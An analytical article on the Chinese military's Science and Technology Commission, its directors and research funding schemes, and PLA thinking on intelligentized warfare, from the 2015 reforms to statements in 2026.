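# The Chinese military's Science and Technology Commission and the idea of intelligentized warfare

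## What the Commission is, and the three stages of Chinese military modernization

The Science and Technology Commission of China's Central Military Commission (中央军委科学技术委员会, hereafter the Commission) manages and funds defense research for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC). Outsiders study the Commission because its choices may be an early sign of the weapons the PLA will want in ten or twenty years. They also study it because its first director, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, prominently argued that warfare built on artificial intelligence is the next stage after warfare built on information technology.

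### Origin in the reform of 2015 and 2016

Until the end of 2015, four "general departments" ran the PLA from day to day: the General Staff, General Political, General Logistics and General Armament Departments. They stood between the CMC and the troops and had become centers of power in their own right. In November 2015 Xi announced that he would abolish them, and in January 2016 he divided their work among fifteen smaller organs that answer directly to the CMC: seven departments (counting the General Office), three commissions and five lesser offices. The leadership of these organs took time to settle, and ten of the fifteen heads had recently changed when the Indian research group CCAS compiled an early list of them.

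The General Armament Department had been responsible for the PLA's weapons since 1998. Most of it became the CMC's Equipment Development Department, while the new Science and Technology Commission took over managing defense research. In *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, Tai Ming Cheung (2023) described the Equipment Development Department to a US congressional advisory commission as the military's main organization for developing, testing and buying armaments.

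The Commission's predecessor was the Science and Technology Committee of the General Armament Department, a body of senior scientists and officers who advised the department on technology. Liu Guozhi had directed it since July 2014. The reform moved this advisory function out of the department, which bought weapons, and placed it alongside the department under the CMC. Earlier reorganizations had also changed how these functions were grouped. In 1982 the leadership merged several military science and industry bodies into a single commission for defense science and industry, and in 1998 it split off the military half of that commission to form the core of the General Armament Department. Chinese leaders have thus repeatedly moved the boundary between the people who think about future technology and the people who buy weapons. In 2016 they separated the two more sharply than before, although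 they gave the Commission a lower grade than the theater commands that direct operations.

### What the Commission does

Cheung lists three duties for the Commission: managing defense research strategically, promoting home-grown innovation, and promoting military-civil fusion. In practice, strategic management concerns which fields the PLA backs over the long run and how the many research institutes fit together, not the running of individual laboratories or weapons programs.

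The call for home-grown innovation responds to China's long reliance on foreign technology. For decades, its defense establishment advanced by absorbing that technology and turning it into products. As a result, Cheung explains, the overwhelming share of its research money went to development and comparatively little to basic science. This approach is sensible for catching up, but it works less well for a military that wants to lead, because a leader has nobody to copy. Foreign governments can also cut off the supply of technology in the meantime.

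Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military work, and military resources into civilian work. The phrase has become less common in official documents, but the policy continues. Cheung points out that China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025, dropped the phrase but still called for joint civil and military development in artificial intelligence, quantum technology, biotechnology, space and several other fields.

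It is harder to judge how much power these duties give the Commission. Cheung counts its head among the officials with influence over future weapons, along with the heads of the Equipment Development Department, the state agency that manages the defense industry, and a high-level group that oversees major projects such as strategic deterrent weapons. Observers have also compared the Commission to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. But the Equipment Development Department produces the national strategy for weapons development, which gives the long-term rationale for what the PLA acquires. Cheung thinks that representatives of the Commission probably sit on the working group that drafts the PLA's five-year plan. He infers this from how civilian ministries draft theirs, because little open information exists on the military process. The Commission and the Equipment Development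 Department also both have "research" in their remit, so their responsibilities partly overlap.

The Commission is easy to confuse with the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which the leadership created in March 2023 to oversee China's drive for technological self-reliance. That body belongs to the Party's Central Committee and coordinates science policy across civilian ministries, research institutes and industry. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee. His role became public only in June 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. The short Chinese names differ by two characters (军委科技委 for the military body, 中央科技委 for the Party's), and writers in English use the initials CSTC for both.

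### The directors

Liu Guozhi led the Commission from January 2016 until 2021. A microwave specialist, he studied at Tsinghua University and worked at the military's Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology. Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral and systems engineer, succeeded him. Zhao had taught for years at the naval academy in Dalian and had been the Commission's deputy director since June 2018. He specialized in command-and-control information systems, the software and networks that commanders use to follow a battle and issue orders. Both men were members of the Party's Central Committee. Liu also belonged to China's national academy of sciences, and Zhao to its national academy of engineering.

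Caixin's *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026) reported that the Chinese Academy of Engineering took down Zhao's name and biography in August 2026. Liu's name had also disappeared from the list of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Caixin Global's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) added that neither removal was officially announced. Two months later, a meeting of the Central Committee confirmed Zhao's expulsion from the Party for serious violations of discipline and law. The meeting's communiqué, Xinhua's *受权发布|中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), lists him among sixteen officers, several of them very senior generals.

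The communiqué gives no details of what Zhao did and does not mention his post. Liu, whose term on the Central Committee had ended in 2022, does not appear in it, so it gives no reason for his removal from the academy. The date Zhao stopped being director is also uncertain. The Epoch Times' *中共军委科技委前主任赵晓哲被工程院除名* (2026) describes him as still in the post on April 25, 2025, when the Politburo held a study session on artificial intelligence and a deputy director, Xu Weijin, went in his place. The Epoch Times is fiercely hostile to the Party, and its account of the absence needs confirmation from elsewhere. By August 18, 2026, Caixin was calling Zhao the former director. If both reports are right, he lost the job in the sixteen months between. Neither The Epoch Times nor the communiqué names a successor.

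### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

Chinese military planners describe modernization in three stages, and the Commission's work is hard to understand without them. Finding and striking a warship at sea is a useful example for comparing the stages because the target moves. The descriptions below illustrate the terms and do not describe particular Chinese systems.

Mechanization (机械化) means equipping a force with the vehicles, ships, aircraft and guns of the industrial age. Cheung associates it with large, low-technology ground forces, and in 2023 he judged that a large majority of PLA units were still of this kind. A mechanized force looks for the warship with a patrol aircraft. The crew spots the ship by eye or on radar and radios its position to headquarters, where someone marks it on a chart. Bombers or missile boats then set out for that position and must find the ship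 again with their own sensors before firing.

The weakness of this method is delay. A ship moving at speed *v* can be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)² at time *t* after the sighting. At 30 knots, the circle covers about 2,800 square nautical miles after one hour. Reducing the delay to ten minutes makes the search area 36 times smaller, about 79 square nautical miles, because the area depends on the square of the time.

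Informatization (信息化, also rendered as "informationization" in official English texts) shortens that delay by linking the force through sensors, computers and networks. Cheung describes the resulting units as smaller, highly mobile and organized around the network. For the same warship, satellites, long-range radars and drones now feed their detections into a shared picture. Analysts at a command post compare the detections, decide that three of them belong to one ship, and pass its position to a missile battery hundreds of miles away whose crew never sees the target. The missile can receive corrections in flight. People now slow the process because they must look at the images, tell the warship from the tankers and fishing boats around it, and choose which battery fires. As the number of sensors grows, the analysts fall behind.

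Intelligentization (智能化) means building artificial intelligence and related technologies into weapons, command and organization. Cheung, who spells it "intelligenization", lists quantum information, big data, cloud computing and networked devices alongside AI, and expects the shift to bring more autonomous and unmanned weapons. In the search for the ship, software would sift the images and signals, pick out the likely warship, predict its course and propose a launcher. Unmanned aircraft might redirect themselves to keep the ship in view when clouds or jamming blocked a satellite. A commander could approve each strike, or set limits in advance and let the machines act within them. Informatization uses networks to get data to a person faster, and intelligentization hands part of that person's judgment to the system.

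Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of CNA, a US research organization, surveyed 52 Chinese articles on the subject. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), they explain that "intelligent warfare" tends to mean the use of artificial intelligence in war itself, whereas "military intelligentization" covers its use for any military purpose, which would include logistics or training. Chinese writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and most never define intelligent warfare explicitly. In what follows, intelligentized warfare is the form of war that people expect, and intelligentization is the process of preparing for it.

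The PLA pursues the three stages at once rather than finishing one before starting the next. In the 14th Five-Year Plan, the leadership set the goal of speeding up the integration of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The example of the ship shows a practical reason for this. Software that recognizes warships is useless without satellites to supply the images and links to carry them, and the missile still needs an engine and a warhead. A force made up largely of mechanized units cannot skip to the last stage, but it can try to design the software, the network and the weapon together. That way it avoids building a network for human operators that it would soon have to rebuild for machines. The drawback is that programs at very different levels of maturity compete for money and skilled people.

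### How much authority a Chinese source carries

Almost everything outsiders know about intelligentization comes from Chinese texts, which differ greatly in how far they commit the PLA. From most to least authoritative, the relevant kinds are leaders' speeches, defense white papers, military textbooks, *PLA Daily* articles, and the writings of individual scholars. This ranking is a rule of thumb for how firmly a text binds the PLA, not for whether its claims about technology are correct.

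Xi's formal speeches rank first because officials below him have to act on them. The weightiest is the report that the Party's leader delivers to its congress every five years. In his report on October 18, 2017, Xi told the PLA to accelerate the development of military intelligentization, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan chose that day as the start of their survey. Defense white papers rank next. They formally state government policy, but the government writes them partly for foreign readers and cares how it appears to them. Textbooks from the PLA's academies, such as the successive editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, show what the PLA teaches its officers, but the scholars who write them may run ahead of policy or lag behind it.

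The *PLA Daily* is the CMC's official newspaper. An article there shows that the institution was willing to have an idea discussed under its name, not that it had adopted the idea. Three quarters of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey came from the *PLA Daily* and one other PLA-affiliated paper, and the two analysts warn that the ideas in them may not represent official policy. Their findings support this warning, since most of the writers expected humans to stay in command of autonomous weapons while a minority expected machines to eventually replace humans completely, and these positions cannot both be policy. Articles that individual scholars, including those in uniform, publish elsewhere under their own names carry the least weight, although a writer's office can add to it. An article by the serving director of a CMC organ, as Liu was, counts for more than one by a lecturer.

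More authoritative Chinese sources tend to give less detail. Xi's instruction of 2017 is a single phrase, while an obscure colonel may spend several pages on how swarms of drones would divide up their targets. An analyst who wants specifics therefore has to rely more on the sources that are least binding on the PLA. The documents that would be both authoritative and detailed are secret. Cheung notes that the weapons development strategy and the construction plans for carrying it out are classified, and that Chinese publications refer to them only occasionally. On December 31, 2015, in an article marking the General Armament Department's reorganization, the department's newspaper disclosed for the first time that the planners worked from a twenty-year strategy, a ten-year outline and three five-year plans.

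## The case for intelligentized warfare as the next stage

Chinese advocates of intelligentized warfare argue from history that every way of fighting eventually reaches a limit, and that the technology to overcome it develops within the old way of fighting. Wang Huaimin, a computer scientist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, makes this argument in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑* (2024). In his account, mechanization produced the computer, which raised the limit on what a mechanized force could do and began the age of informatization. Informatization then produced artificial intelligence, which Wang expects to raise the limit again. According to the Taiwanese scholar Hsieh Yu-lin in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (2020), PLA writers also use a longer sequence, in which intelligentized war is the fifth generation, after wars of blades, firearms, machines and information.

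Such a sequence of stages doesn't show when the next one will arrive or which country will gain from it. The advocates therefore also claim that AI will make combat too fast for people to follow, and that a latecomer can use the change to overtake the leader.

### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

The first prompt came from the United States. By January 2015 the Pentagon was promoting its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of rivals through AI, robotics, autonomous systems and big data. (In two earlier "offsets", American planners had relied on nuclear weapons and then on precision weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger forces.) PLA researchers followed the plan closely, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania. One of them, Pang Hongliang of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in the *PLA Daily* on January 28, 2016 that an intelligentized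 military revolution was dawning. Pang had published a book on the subject in the early 2000s. Chinese writers also studied Deep Green, a DARPA project of the mid-2000s to build software that would generate courses of action for a commander and predict their results.

Six weeks after Pang's article, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Kania points out that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, drew lessons this time from a game. On April 2, 2016, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, which advises the CMC directly, published a summary of a workshop on the match and the intelligentization of command. Scholars from the academy and the PLA's two leading universities took part. Kania cites the summary as evidence that the PLA feared a new "generational gap" between itself and the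 US military.

Go impressed these scholars because it seemed to require judgment as well as calculation. They reasoned that if software could plan across a Go board, it might also help plan a campaign. Writing in the *PLA Daily* in 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. But Go's rules never change and both players see the whole board, whereas a commander sees only part of the battlefield and faces an enemy who is trying to deceive him. AlphaGo could also improve by playing against itself millions of times, while a commander cannot fight the same war repeatedly to gather data.

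AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, China's top player, in May 2017. Zhu Qichao, a strategist at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017) that the win suggested AI would be central to the next technological revolution. Zhu also asked how to deal with the security problems that AI could cause if the defense sector used it badly.

### Speed and the "singularity"

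Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article on AI on March 18, 2016, three days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo. Chen predicted a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), a point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat. PLA writers often describe that pace in terms of the OODA loop, the American pilot John Boyd's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle first changes the situation while its opponent is still trying to understand it.

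An example with invented numbers shows how people become the obstacle as software improves. Suppose that sensors and software take 60 seconds to find a target and propose a response, and an officer takes 30 seconds to approve it. The officer accounts for a third of the 90-second cycle. If better software cut the first step to 2 seconds, the cycle would fall to 32 seconds, and the officer would account for 94 percent of it. Further improvements to the software would barely shorten the cycle unless the officer stopped approving each action. An enemy with equally good software and no approval step would complete sixteen cycles in the same 32 seconds.

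Under this pressure, commanders would move from "in the loop" (人在回路中), where they approve each decision, to "on the loop" (人在回路上), where they supervise and keep final authority. Kania describes PLA writers who expect machines to do most of the fighting while people plan, administer and command.

The argument is strongest where seconds already decide the outcome, as in air defense and ships' defenses against missiles, much of which militaries have long automated. It is weaker for decisions such as whether to start a blockade, which leaders weigh over days or weeks. Most PLA writers also do not want to remove the commander. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of the PLA debate, Iida (2020) found that they expect people and machines to make most decisions together, each compensating for the other's weaknesses. These writers also expect the battlefield to spread into a "virtual space"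 that includes the thinking of enemy leaders.

If machines set the pace of battle, the side with better algorithms gains an advantage that its enemy may not be able to offset with more ships or soldiers. PLA theorists call this an "algorithm contest" (算法博弈), which *A Smarter Battlefield?* (Eastwood, 2019) examines among other ideas. The theorists hope AI will let Chinese troops understand a battle sooner and more clearly than the enemy does.

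The advocates thought China had an advantage in the data that algorithms need. Zhu and two colleagues described data as the strategic resource of the information age, and one forecast at the time was that China would have 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. But civilian data, such as records of shopping and street traffic, does little to help an algorithm recognize an American destroyer by its radar signals. Kania warned that the PLA might struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and those of its adversaries.

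### Overtaking on the bend

The claim about latecomers has a slogan, 弯道超车, literally "overtaking a car on a bend". The faster car stays ahead on a straight road, but on a bend both drivers have to slow down and the one behind can cut inside. English translations include "turn sharply to surpass" and, in Kania's work, "change paradigms".

The United States built its lead in ships, aircraft, sensors and networks over decades, and the PLA cannot quickly match it by building the same things. If AI changes what makes a military strong, part of that lead loses its value. A force with fewer old weapons also has less to give up and fewer officers whose careers depend on those weapons. In *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), Kania added a reason to think the next contest would be closer. The US military had no serious rival in the technologies behind its precision weapons, whereas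 China is competing in AI from the start.

History gives this argument mixed support. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior that it devalued every older one, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Germany took the opportunity to build dreadnoughts too, but Britain built more. In *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, Koichiro Takagi (2022), a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, cites a more encouraging precedent for the PLA, Germany's 1940 campaign against France. Most of the German army still relied on horses and foot soldiers, but its small mechanized part helped it defeat France in 42 days. Takagi concludes that the PLA might catch up with the US military by intelligentizing only a small part of its forces.

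Overtaking also requires access to the technology. Takagi expected American restrictions on semiconductors to be a major setback. Two years later, Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, judged that China could not catch up in military AI in the short term, partly because of such restrictions.

### Whether Liu Guozhi led or followed

Liu's best-known statement of the argument dates from October 22, 2017. The state broadcaster, CCTV, reported it under a headline that called military intelligentization a strategic opportunity for the PLA to "turn sharply to surpass". Xi had called for faster development of military intelligentization at the Party congress four days earlier, so the dates alone suggest that Liu was echoing him.

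But Liu had made the same case seven months earlier. On March 7, 2017, the PLA's news site published remarks he made as a delegate to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. According to Kania, he said the world was "entering the era of intelligentization". He expected AI to change how military units organize, fight, equip themselves and generate combat power, leading to a profound military revolution. He warned, "Whoever doesn’t disrupt will be disrupted!" and urged the PLA to overtake on the bend.

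Others in the PLA had discussed these ideas before Liu. In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who ran informatization for the old General Staff Department, described intelligentization as the latest phase of China's information revolution, after digitalization and networking. In June 2016 the *PLA Daily* used 弯道超车 ("overtaking on the curve") in a headline about defense technology. That August, the CMC's Joint Staff Department urged the PLA to exploit AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command. Foreign analysts had also noticed. Two weeks before Liu's remarks in March, Kania testified to a US congressional commission on the PLA's path toward "intelligentized" warfare (*Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017).

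PLA textbooks changed over the same period. Iida recounts that the Academy of Military Science explained war in terms of matter, energy and information in its 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, when PLA debate centered on informatized war. The National Defense University's 2017 edition had a new section on military competition in AI.

Liu therefore spoke before Xi but well after the PLA's scholars and staff officers. The argument was not new, but it had until then come mainly from academies and newspapers, and Liu's rank gave it more weight. No public evidence shows that he influenced Xi's wording. Officials draft a congress report over many months, so Liu may have contributed to the phrase or known in the spring that something like it was coming. The civilian government was moving in the same direction, and its national AI plan of July 2017 listed command decision-making and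 defense equipment among the technology's uses.

### The 2019 white paper in Chinese and English

In July 2019 the government included the idea in its formal account of defense policy, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The official English text describes war as evolving toward informatized warfare and adds that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

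The Chinese text reads 智能化战争初现端倪. The verb 初现 means "to appear for the first time", and 端倪 is a clue or first trace. "The first signs of intelligentized warfare have appeared" would therefore be a closer translation than "on the horizon", which suggests that such warfare is still some way off. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) translated the clause similarly, writing that the beginnings of such warfare "can be seen", and singled out the sentence as a new official view of the form of war.

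The translators also left out "accelerating" (加速), which describes the shift toward informatized warfare in the Chinese text. Kania restored it when she quoted the sentence in China Brief's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* (2019), but kept "on the horizon".

The sentence belongs to a passage on worldwide military competition and does not claim that China already had intelligentized forces. In both languages, informatized warfare is the main trend. Still, the sentence goes further than the previous white paper, *China's Military Strategy* (2015), published four years earlier, because it applies "intelligent" to warfare itself. The 2015 paper listed "intelligent" weapons among the trends in equipment, along with stealthy and unmanned ones, but named only informatized warfare as the form that war was taking.

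In the next paragraph of the 2019 paper, the government concedes with unusual frankness that the PLA has not finished mechanizing and urgently needs to improve its informatization. It warns of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in technology, and concludes that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The admission is broader in Chinese, where the large remaining gap (差距还很大) is measured against both the world's best forces and China's own security needs. The English version replaces the gap in meeting those needs with a call for "greater efforts".

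Such candor reassures foreign readers and, at home, supports the advocates' case for spending on new technology. China Brief published Kania's judgment that the document's purposes were signaling and propaganda. But the admission also fits what the PLA says elsewhere about its shortcomings, so it is hard to dismiss as insincere.

The white paper contains little about the Commission. Kania's account of its passage on research reform instead names a CMC committee that steers military research (军委军事科学研究指导委员会) and the Academy of Military Science, which the government designated to lead that research. The government evidently endorsed Liu's idea without endorsing his Commission as the center of the effort.

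### Official wording from 2020 to 2026

The government's 2019 white paper still treated intelligentization as something of an addition, calling for the integrated development of mechanization and informatization, and then separately for faster intelligentization. In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee put all three into one phrase in its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan.

Xi used the combined phrase in his report to the Party congress of October 2022. He also told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Xi had already ordered faster intelligentization at the 2017 congress, so Takagi is too late in dating the national leadership's acceptance of intelligentization into defense policy to 2022. In 2022 Xi went beyond developing the technology and, for the first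 time, named intelligentized warfare as something the PLA must understand in order to fight.

Xi returned to the subject on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. As Varma (2026) reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, he told the PLA to increase its military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and to "gradually build an intelligent military system". In 2017 he had said "accelerate". The slower wording does not necessarily mean that he is less enthusiastic, because a complete system takes longer to build than any single weapon, but it does suggest that he considers most of the work unfinished nine years after his first instruction. He also insisted that combat capability remained the test of modernization, so intelligent equipment has to be useful in fighting.

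### The argument in 2026

PLA writers can now base their case on real wars instead of the board game Go. Zhu Qichao, who had written about AlphaGo in 2017, told Guo Yuandan (2025) for the *Global Times* article *人工智能成北京香山论坛热点议题* that the heavy use of drones in recent conflicts was changing the relation between cost and effect in war. He expected AI to spread this change to every domain.

Some arguments for intelligentized warfare have become more deterministic. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article of October 24, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances, once armies adopt them, force changes in how they fight, often against the will of commanders. On this view, commanders may delay adapting to AI but cannot avoid it.

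*把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (2026), by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, set out a fuller version of the argument in the same newspaper on November 12. The three writers start from the bottleneck that informatization left, which is that people cannot keep up with the data. They want AI throughout the OODA loop, as Chen Hanghui's argument from speed would suggest. They also argue that a traditional force's strength stays roughly the same throughout a war, while an intelligentized force keeps retraining its software on data from the fighting, so whichever side improves faster pulls further ahead the longer the war lasts.

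The three writers also want to reorganize command. They argue that a hierarchy that passes reports up and orders down is too slow, so commanders should write the rules of engagement and the limits of authority in advance. Large numbers of "micro decision centers" would then act on their own within those rules. This would be a considerable change for the PLA. Kania observed in 2017 that its senior officers were reluctant to delegate and sometimes bypassed the chain of command to direct small units themselves.

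Sheng, Liang and Song expect the transition to have three phases. At first, the PLA adds AI to its existing structure and gains efficiency in places. Once AI is widespread enough, the old structure gets in the way, and the PLA has to rebuild its command and units around the technology. In the last phase, the whole force can sense, decide, coordinate and adapt by itself. People would move from in the loop to on the loop, and perhaps eventually out of it, but they would still design the rules and make the final judgments.

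The writers are more open about the dangers than Liu was in his remarks of March 2017. They warn that nobody can fully explain why an AI system reaches a decision, that an enemy could poison its data, and that one failure could spread through a connected force and collapse the whole system. They also fear that autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start. Their remedies include human review points in the chain of decisions and a rule that returns the decision to people whenever the system's confidence is low. Each review restores some of the delay that AI was supposed to remove, and the software would have to hand decisions back most often in uncertain, confusing situations, which are common in war.

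## What research the Commission pays for, and how far it sets priorities

Liu Guozhi's advocacy matters more if the Commission he directed could back it with money. Observers who think it could do so often call the Commission China's counterpart to DARPA. Cheung mentioned this comparison in his testimony but did not argue for it.

DARPA, which the Pentagon created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, pays for research too risky for the army, navy and air force to fund themselves. It runs no laboratories. Its program managers, who usually stay only a few years, pick a hard problem, hire teams from universities and companies, and drop what fails. The services then decide whether to buy the results. Like DARPA, the Commission pays outsiders, including civilians, for early research. It is much harder to see how the Commission's officials choose problems, whether they cancel failing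 projects, and what becomes of the results.

### The rapid response team

In one of its better-documented efforts, the Commission looks for technology that companies already have. Nanchang Hangkong University, an aviation university in southern China, keeps a guide for staff seeking research money, *各类科技项目信息指南*. According to the guide, the Commission set up the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Rapid Response Team (国防科技创新快速响应小组). The team publishes the military's needs in frontier technology and invites quick commercial solutions. It accepts applications all year and handles them in batches.

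CMC staff and Shenzhen city officials run the team together, according to The Diplomat (2020). Shenzhen is home to Huawei and the drone maker DJI, so it is an obvious place to look for commercial electronics. The joint staffing supports reports that the team is based there, but does not prove them. The Diplomat adds that the team manages a funding program called the National Defense Science and Technology Special Innovation Zone, which an innovation bureau inside the Commission appears to sponsor. The "zone" seems to be a way of paying for research rather than a place.

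In April 2018 the team reportedly called for projects that could be finished in six to twelve months, including software to recognize ships in video. The deadline and topic still need to be checked against the original notice. The timescale is plausible, because the Nanchang guide describes a "rapid support" scheme whose first stage also lasts six to twelve months. That stage gives 200,000 to 500,000 yuan, mainly to researchers aged 40 or under, to test whether a risky idea works in principle. If it does, a second stage offers 1 to 2 million yuan over one to two years. Officials do not audit prices or hold interim reviews, and check everything at the end. The university does not name the scheme's sponsor, but The Diplomat discusses "rapid support" together with the special innovation zone.

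Emily de La Bruyère (2021), in *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics*, argued that the United States should study what its adversary wants before deciding which technologies to protect. Horizon Advisory, a consultancy, produced slides on the same research that sort 57 of the team's technology requests and 6 prize-style challenges by subject. The most common subjects are autonomous systems (such as drones and unmanned submarines), sensors, and the networks that connect them. Advanced algorithms and software do not feature prominently, which is surprising given Liu's advocacy. The categories may hide some of the AI, though, since a drone that finds its own way needs advanced software even if the request counts as "autonomy".

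The rapid response team's job is closer to that of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit than to DARPA's. The Pentagon opened the unit in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial products into the military. The rapid response team mostly looks for products that somebody already sells or soon could, rather than paying people to invent new ones, as DARPA does.

### The 173 Plan technology fund

The 173 Plan, a program of basic defense research, is closer to what DARPA funds. It includes a fund for named technology fields, which pays for work on new principles, concepts and methods. Researchers aged 45 or under lead most of the projects. In the round that the Nanchang guide describes, the fund offered 403 research directions: 19 in a public class, 295 across 28 fields in Class A, and 89 across 14 fields in Class B. The guide does not explain the letters, but the name of the public class implies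 that the other two have restricted circulation. If so, outsiders could read fewer than 5% of the directions.

Military AI (军事智能) comes first among the fifteen main fields in the guide, ahead of advanced materials, carbon-based materials, manufacturing and energy, but the order does not show how the money is divided. The fund gives 2 to 3 million yuan to a "key" project and no more than 1 million to a "general" one, for at most three years in either case. Ten general grants for military AI would therefore cost at most 10 million yuan, while five key projects in advanced materials could cost 15 million. Spending listed under military AI could also understate the total for AI, because target detection, computing and software, and simulation are separate fields. Without the number and type of grants in each field, nobody can tell whether AI receives more or less money than its place on the list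 suggests.

The Commission probably has a role in the fund. The Nanchang guide covers the fund and the rapid response team in one entry and applies the 173 Plan's name to the team, but it names the Commission only as the team's founder. The fund's own application guide should identify the body that issues the money.

### Paying to study DARPA

The Commission has also paid for research on DARPA. In December 2020 a Chinese journal published *美国数据智能领域国防预研布局分析*, a survey of American military AI research by Liu Lingqi, Qin Hao and colleagues. The funding line lists the Commission's strategic pilot plan (战略先导计划), project number XM2019CX1022. The four contributors came from Tsinghua University, the PLA's National Defense University and a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned arms company.

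They picked ten projects from DARPA's budget documents by funding, core technology and duration. Five concern the foundations of AI. One of these, Machine Common Sense, is meant to model the basic understanding of the world that people acquire early in life. The other five concern people and machines working together. Explainable AI, for instance, is meant to let software give military users the reasons for its conclusions, and another project generates competing explanations of events from data that may be noisy, contradictory or deliberately deceptive. In 2020 the Commission was already paying for a study of American work on these problems, and PLA writers were still warning about unexplained decisions and poisoned data in 2026.

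Liu Lingqi and colleagues wrote that China's military AI suffered from weak core code and frequent flaws in algorithms, and that techniques such as adaptive learning and swarm intelligence were not yet ready to leap ahead. They recommended more basic research, practical uses such as autonomous robots and intelligent logistics equipment, and Chinese control of key technologies, above all advanced AI chips, to escape American and European restrictions.

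This is good evidence that the Commission wanted to know what DARPA was doing, but weaker evidence that it works like DARPA, since any rival would want the same information. None of the three recommendations is to copy how DARPA hires program managers or ends projects. A funding line also does not show whether the Commission chose the topic or took the advice.

The paper lists DARPA's Explainable AI project at about $26 million for fiscal year 2020 alone (the table's heading gives the unit as tens of thousands of dollars, but the amounts only make sense in millions). The largest 173 Plan grant is 3 million yuan, or roughly $400,000, and may have to last three years. But DARPA divides a project's budget among several teams, so one Chinese grant corresponds to one team's share at most. A fair comparison would use the total of all 173 Plan grants on the same problem, which is not public.

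### The other funders and planners

Even if the Commission closely resembled DARPA, that would not make it the main body that sets the PLA's priorities, because DARPA does not play that role for the Pentagon. DARPA accounted for about $3.6 billion of the $106.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for research, development and testing in fiscal year 2021, or 3.3 percent, according to Liu Lingqi and colleagues. It matters because some of its risky projects succeed and the services then spend far larger sums on the results.

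In China the Equipment Development Department writes the national weapons strategy, so it has a stronger formal claim than the Commission to set priorities. Cheung explains that the services also write their own weapons strategies, and that the armament offices at both levels have five-year plans. He thinks they almost certainly compete hard to get their preferences into those plans, because a place in a plan brings years of money. The Commission probably helps draft the PLA's overall plan, but so do the department, the services and the Academy of Military Science.

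The Equipment Development Department also competes with the Commission for civilian inventions, through a program called Huiyan (慧眼, "discerning eye"). In *2023 年度“慧眼行动”创新成果征集公告* (2023), the department invited entries from universities, private companies, state laboratories and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Applicants had to show that the principle worked and that the invention had an important military use. They also had to deliver their application on a disc, in person, through channels for classified material. The department normally runs the program twice a year, according to Wang Hsiu-wen's *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (2025), a study from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research.

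The Nanchang guide gives the terms of all these schemes:

| Scheme | Sponsor | Money per project (yuan) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid support, first stage | Not named | 200,000 to 500,000 | 6 to 12 months |
| Rapid support, second stage | Not named | 1 to 2 million | 1 to 2 years |
| 173 Plan fund, general project | Probably the Commission | Up to 1 million | Up to 3 years |
| 173 Plan fund, key project | Probably the Commission | 2 to 3 million | Up to 3 years |
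| Huiyan, immature technology | Equipment Development Department | Usually up to 2 million | Up to 2 years |
| Huiyan, technology close to use | Equipment Development Department | Usually up to 10 million | In use within 1 to 2 years |

The department's largest grants are thus more than three times the size of the 173 Plan's, partly because turning an invention into equipment costs more than testing an idea. The difference also suggests a rough division of labor, in which the Commission backs early ideas and the department takes up those that are nearly ready. But their roles overlap, because Huiyan also supports immature technology and the rapid response team looks for finished products.

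A third funder is the state agency that manages the defense industry (国家国防科技工业局, or SASTIND). In June 2018 it issued a guide to basic and frontier research, *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南（2018年）*, with six themes. The first was intelligent detection, recognition and autonomous control, and the second combined brain-computer research with biology. Two separate funders put AI at the top of their lists, so the Commission's list is poor evidence that the Commission was leading the others. Both may have been following Xi's 2017 instruction. SASTIND also told applicants to coordinate with civilian and military research plans and to apply through only one channel, which suggests it was worried about paying for the same work twice.

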